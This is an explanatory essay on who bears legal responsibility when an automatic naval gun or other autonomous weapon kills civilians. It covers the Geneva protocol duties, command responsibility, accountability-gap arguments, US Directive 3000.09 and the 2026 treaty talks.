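If the frigate's gun has to fire in less than two seconds and hits an airliner, nobody on the frigate will have had time to press the hold-fire key. The law can still hold someone responsible, but mostly for what they did or failed to do earlier.

The main treaty rules on attacks, in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, place duties on states and people, not on machines. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

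### Those who plan or decide

Under Article 57 of the protocol, the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack must:

1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian
2. take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
3. refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

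Defensive fire counts as an attack, so these duties could in principle cover the frigate's gun. But the protocol mainly protects civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", a slightly less demanding standard than the one on land, according to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary. A munition over a market is therefore subject to stricter rules than a gun firing out to sea.

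When the gun is in automatic mode, nobody orders a particular burst, so it is unclear who "decides upon" the attack. The most natural candidates are the officer who switched the gun to automatic and the people who set its arc and criteria. Switzerland joined the protocol with a reservation that limited the duties of those who decide upon an attack to commanders of battalions or larger units, but withdrew the reservation in 2005.

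### What is feasible in 28 seconds?

Britain and several other states define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. A supervisor with seconds to decide therefore has a much lighter duty than one with a week. For the frigate facing a Mach 2.5 missile that first appears at 28 km, the precautions might divide as follows.

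| Layer | Time to take precautions | A precaution that is probably feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Seconds | Reading the track's height and speed |
| Tactical action officer | Seconds | Asking for one further check |
| Captain | Hours | Choosing the gun's mode and arc with local air routes in mind |
| Group commander | Hours or days | Telling every ship when friendly aircraft will return |
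| Authors of the rules of engagement | Months | Deciding which contacts the gun may fire at automatically |
| Political leadership | Months | Deciding whether to send a ship with this weapon into a busy strait |

A navy could try to exploit this definition by buying a weapon that leaves its operators only two seconds, so that they could truthfully say no check was feasible. The second duty largely addresses this, because it requires people to choose the weapon with care, and they have time to do so. A captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode beneath an airline route cannot easily use lack of time as a defence, because that choice caused it.

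Article 57 also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify who must do this. Britain's declaration on joining limits the duty to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

Britain's reading of the duty to stop an attack is close to the idea of the highest layer in reach. Against the Mach 2.5 missile at 28 km, the operator and the tactical action officer would have the duty, but the captain would not. If the missile first appeared at 5 km, nobody would have it. For a munition that can circle for ten minutes, the duty would extend up to the battalion headquarters, unless jamming cut the link. This reading is sensible, since a court can hardly punish people for failing to do the impossible, but it also means that nobody has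 a duty to stop an attack exactly when supervision has failed completely.

### When a commander answers for others

Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know the rules, and to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and failed to take all feasible measures within their power.

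Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, turns a similar idea into criminal liability. A military commander is liable if all of the following are true:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
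- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the proper authorities.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. This is control over people, and it can last well beyond the point of no return. The group commander who would be 13 seconds too late to stop a shot at the slower missile can still order an inquiry into the crew the next morning, but punishing the gun would serve no purpose.

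Distance also affects what a court can expect of a commander. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in another country.

Suppose the frigate's gun shoots down an airliner during a war.

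| What happened | Has a subordinate committed a crime? | Could the captain be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistook the airliner for a missile, and so did the operator | Probably not | Not under Article 28 |
| The operator recognised the airliner and deliberately let the gun fire | Probably | Yes, if the captain should have foreseen it and did nothing, or perhaps for covering it up |
| The captain knew that the gun had mislabelled two airliners that month, but left it in automatic mode | Probably not | Not under Article 28, but possibly for the captain's own recklessness |
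| The captain recognised the airliner and ordered the shot | The captain has | Yes, directly |

The third case is the hardest. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge of a result means awareness that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, so awareness of a risk is usually not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal was more willing to convict for recklessness, as in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo.

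A lethal machine makes this distinction awkward because it repeats the same risk. If one shot in 20 hits a civilian, a commander who permits one shot is taking a 5 per cent risk. If the errors are independent, a commander who permits 100 such shots can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will hit a civilian. A prosecutor could argue that the second commander knew a civilian would be hit. The defence would reply that the commander did not intend any particular shot to hit a civilian and hoped that none would. International courts have not settled how to treat such cases.

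### Is there an accountability gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that there is a gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could not predict, especially if they warned the users about the machine's limits.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for choices that the order to deploy did not determine.
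4. The machine cannot answer either, because nothing would count as punishing it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

Human Rights Watch made a more legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). It argued that a robot cannot form criminal intent, and so cannot commit a crime for which its commander could answer. A court could convict someone who deliberately used the robot to kill civilians, but not someone whose robot killed them unexpectedly. Victims would also struggle to win compensation, because American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity from lawsuits over combat.

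The third step of Sparrow's argument is the easiest to dispute. A person who releases a bull into a crowded street does not choose whom it gores, but can fairly be held responsible for the injuries. A commander who deploys a weapon without knowing how it will behave has made a similar choice. The step is more convincing if the weapon passed careful tests and then failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

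Jens David Ohlin, a law professor, argues in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that a commander can commit a war crime through a machine much as through another person. In his view, the commander answers for using the machine whether or not it counts as an agent. This approach does not depend on a subordinate having committed a crime, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the commander's own state of mind.

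The philosopher Seumas Miller argues in *Shooting to Kill* (2016) that designers, commanders and operators who knowingly contribute to a killing are jointly responsible for it, so he rejects the search for a single culprit. His account fits the frigate, where at least six layers contribute to one burst. But criminal courts convict individuals for what each of them did and knew, so they would need new offences to reflect joint responsibility fully. One such offence could be certifying a weapon after concealing a failed test.

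Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. The case of Iran Air Flight 655 gives his complaint some support. A person fired on the aircraft, killing 290 people, and no court convicted anybody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

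Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. In *War Torts* (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should also pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons when no individual has committed a crime. Compensation would help the victims and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, although a rich government might treat it as a running cost.

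Existing law is adequate for deliberate crimes but weak on honest mistakes, whether a person or a machine fires. Machines make this weakness more serious because they can turn what would have been a decision into a mistake. If a soldier deliberately shoots a man who is surrendering, there is a suspect, but if a munition strikes him because its software did not recognise his raised hands, there may be none unless somebody already knew about the flaw.

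### The moral crumple zone

People can still blame somebody when there is a gap in the law. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and those who built it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the controls and displays.

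The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 shows how the law can assign blame when a person supervises a machine. According to American accident investigators, the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was driving and had cut the number of safety operators from two to one. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company but charged the operator, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator was plainly at fault, but the crash also resulted from relying on one bored person to notice hazards.

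A veto that nobody can use in time would put the frigate's console operator in the same position. The operator needs 13 seconds to use it, and a missile that appears at 5 km leaves 8 seconds at best. If the gun hits a friendly aircraft in that time, an inquiry could truthfully report that an operator was on watch with a working hold-fire key. Investigators could guard against this by comparing the operator's measured delay with the intervention window before asking whether the operator was careless.

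Blame sometimes extends to commanders above the people nearest the machine. In its findings on the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy placed some of the blame on the admiral in charge of the strike group.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is among the most detailed national policies. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term, and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon but can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving ambiguities from the 2012 version in place.

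Other requirements are more definite. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do this, it must stop or get input from the operator, as the 2012 version also required. Controls must show the weapon's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive it.

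If the frigate's gun were American, it would not need that senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment rather than people. The exemption is reasonable for a gun that only shoots at missiles, but it also lets some of the weapons that leave operators the least time to intervene go without the most senior check on their design. They must still pass testing and legal review.

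The exemption also depends on the words "operator-supervised". The definition covers a weapon designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it gives no figure in seconds. A gun could meet the definition if its operator could stop the second burst but not the first, so long as somebody considered the damage from one wrong burst acceptable.

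A weapon's category can depend on its use as well as its design. Under the directive, a homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that doctrine alone keeps some weapons in this category. If the same missile were fired into a crowded strait, it could home in on a ship that nobody selected.

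On 5 June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal adds that the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for certain obligations, but the law firm Crowell & Moring links these to Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so they do not settle who is legally responsible for a shot.

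A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official's position rules out blaming the software but leaves open how to divide blame between an operator with 13 seconds to act and an admiral with a month to prepare. The official also claimed that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

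Congress may write some of this policy into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision to keep authority over lethal force with humans. NOTUS reports that the Senate's bill would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the phrase is again left undefined. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, and those reports might do more to reveal late or missing vetoes.

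### One word in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 an expert group agreed on a report asking states to limit, where necessary, the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A 2025 draft, known to delegates as the rolling text, also sought "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty and reports on the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, considers the September report heavily watered down.

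The main positions at the review conference in November 2026 were these, according to the legal news service Jurist:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
- Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections.
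- The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a state, wanted binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control".

China has taken a position between these groups. In a 2022 working paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the weapon's task and the lack of any way to terminate it once it has started. A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify, so almost any working off switch would take it outside the ban, even if the operator were too slow to use it in time.

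*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate shrank on the last night. At about two in the morning, the mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

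The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They have enough support to try, since 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But a treaty without the United States or Russia would not bind two of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons.

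The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement.

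If "always" applied to every shot, both navies would have to give up the automatic mode of their close-range guns. Neither government has suggested doing so, which makes it more likely that they mean human involvement at some earlier stage. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

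### Who must be able to stop it, and how quickly?

| Text | Who must act | What they must be able to do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Those who plan or decide; for cancelling, nobody in particular | Verify, take precautions, cancel or suspend | As far as feasible, and once the error is apparent |
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87 | Commanders and other superiors | Prevent, suppress and report breaches | No figure |
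| Rome Statute, Article 28 | A commander with effective control | Prevent or punish crimes, or refer them | No figure |
| Directive 3000.09 | The operator of an operator-supervised weapon | Intervene and end the engagement | Before "unacceptable" damage |
| Geneva rolling text, 2025 | Humans | Exercise judgement and control | No figure |
| US and Chinese statements, 2026 | Humans | Take part in decisions, or keep control | "Always" |

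The directive comes closest to an answer, because it names the operator and the power to stop an engagement. None of the texts sets a time in seconds. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, since ten seconds is generous for a circling munition but impossible for a gun facing a missile 5 km away. The think tank ARI has proposed a minimum delay of five seconds, but it would not cover the frigate's gun.

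A rule could instead require each armed force to declare, for every weapon and way of using it, which supervisor can stop a shot and how long that supervisor took to do so in tests. If the force declared that nobody could stop the frigate's gun from firing at a missile first seen at 5 km, the captain would have to sign for that before switching the gun to automatic.
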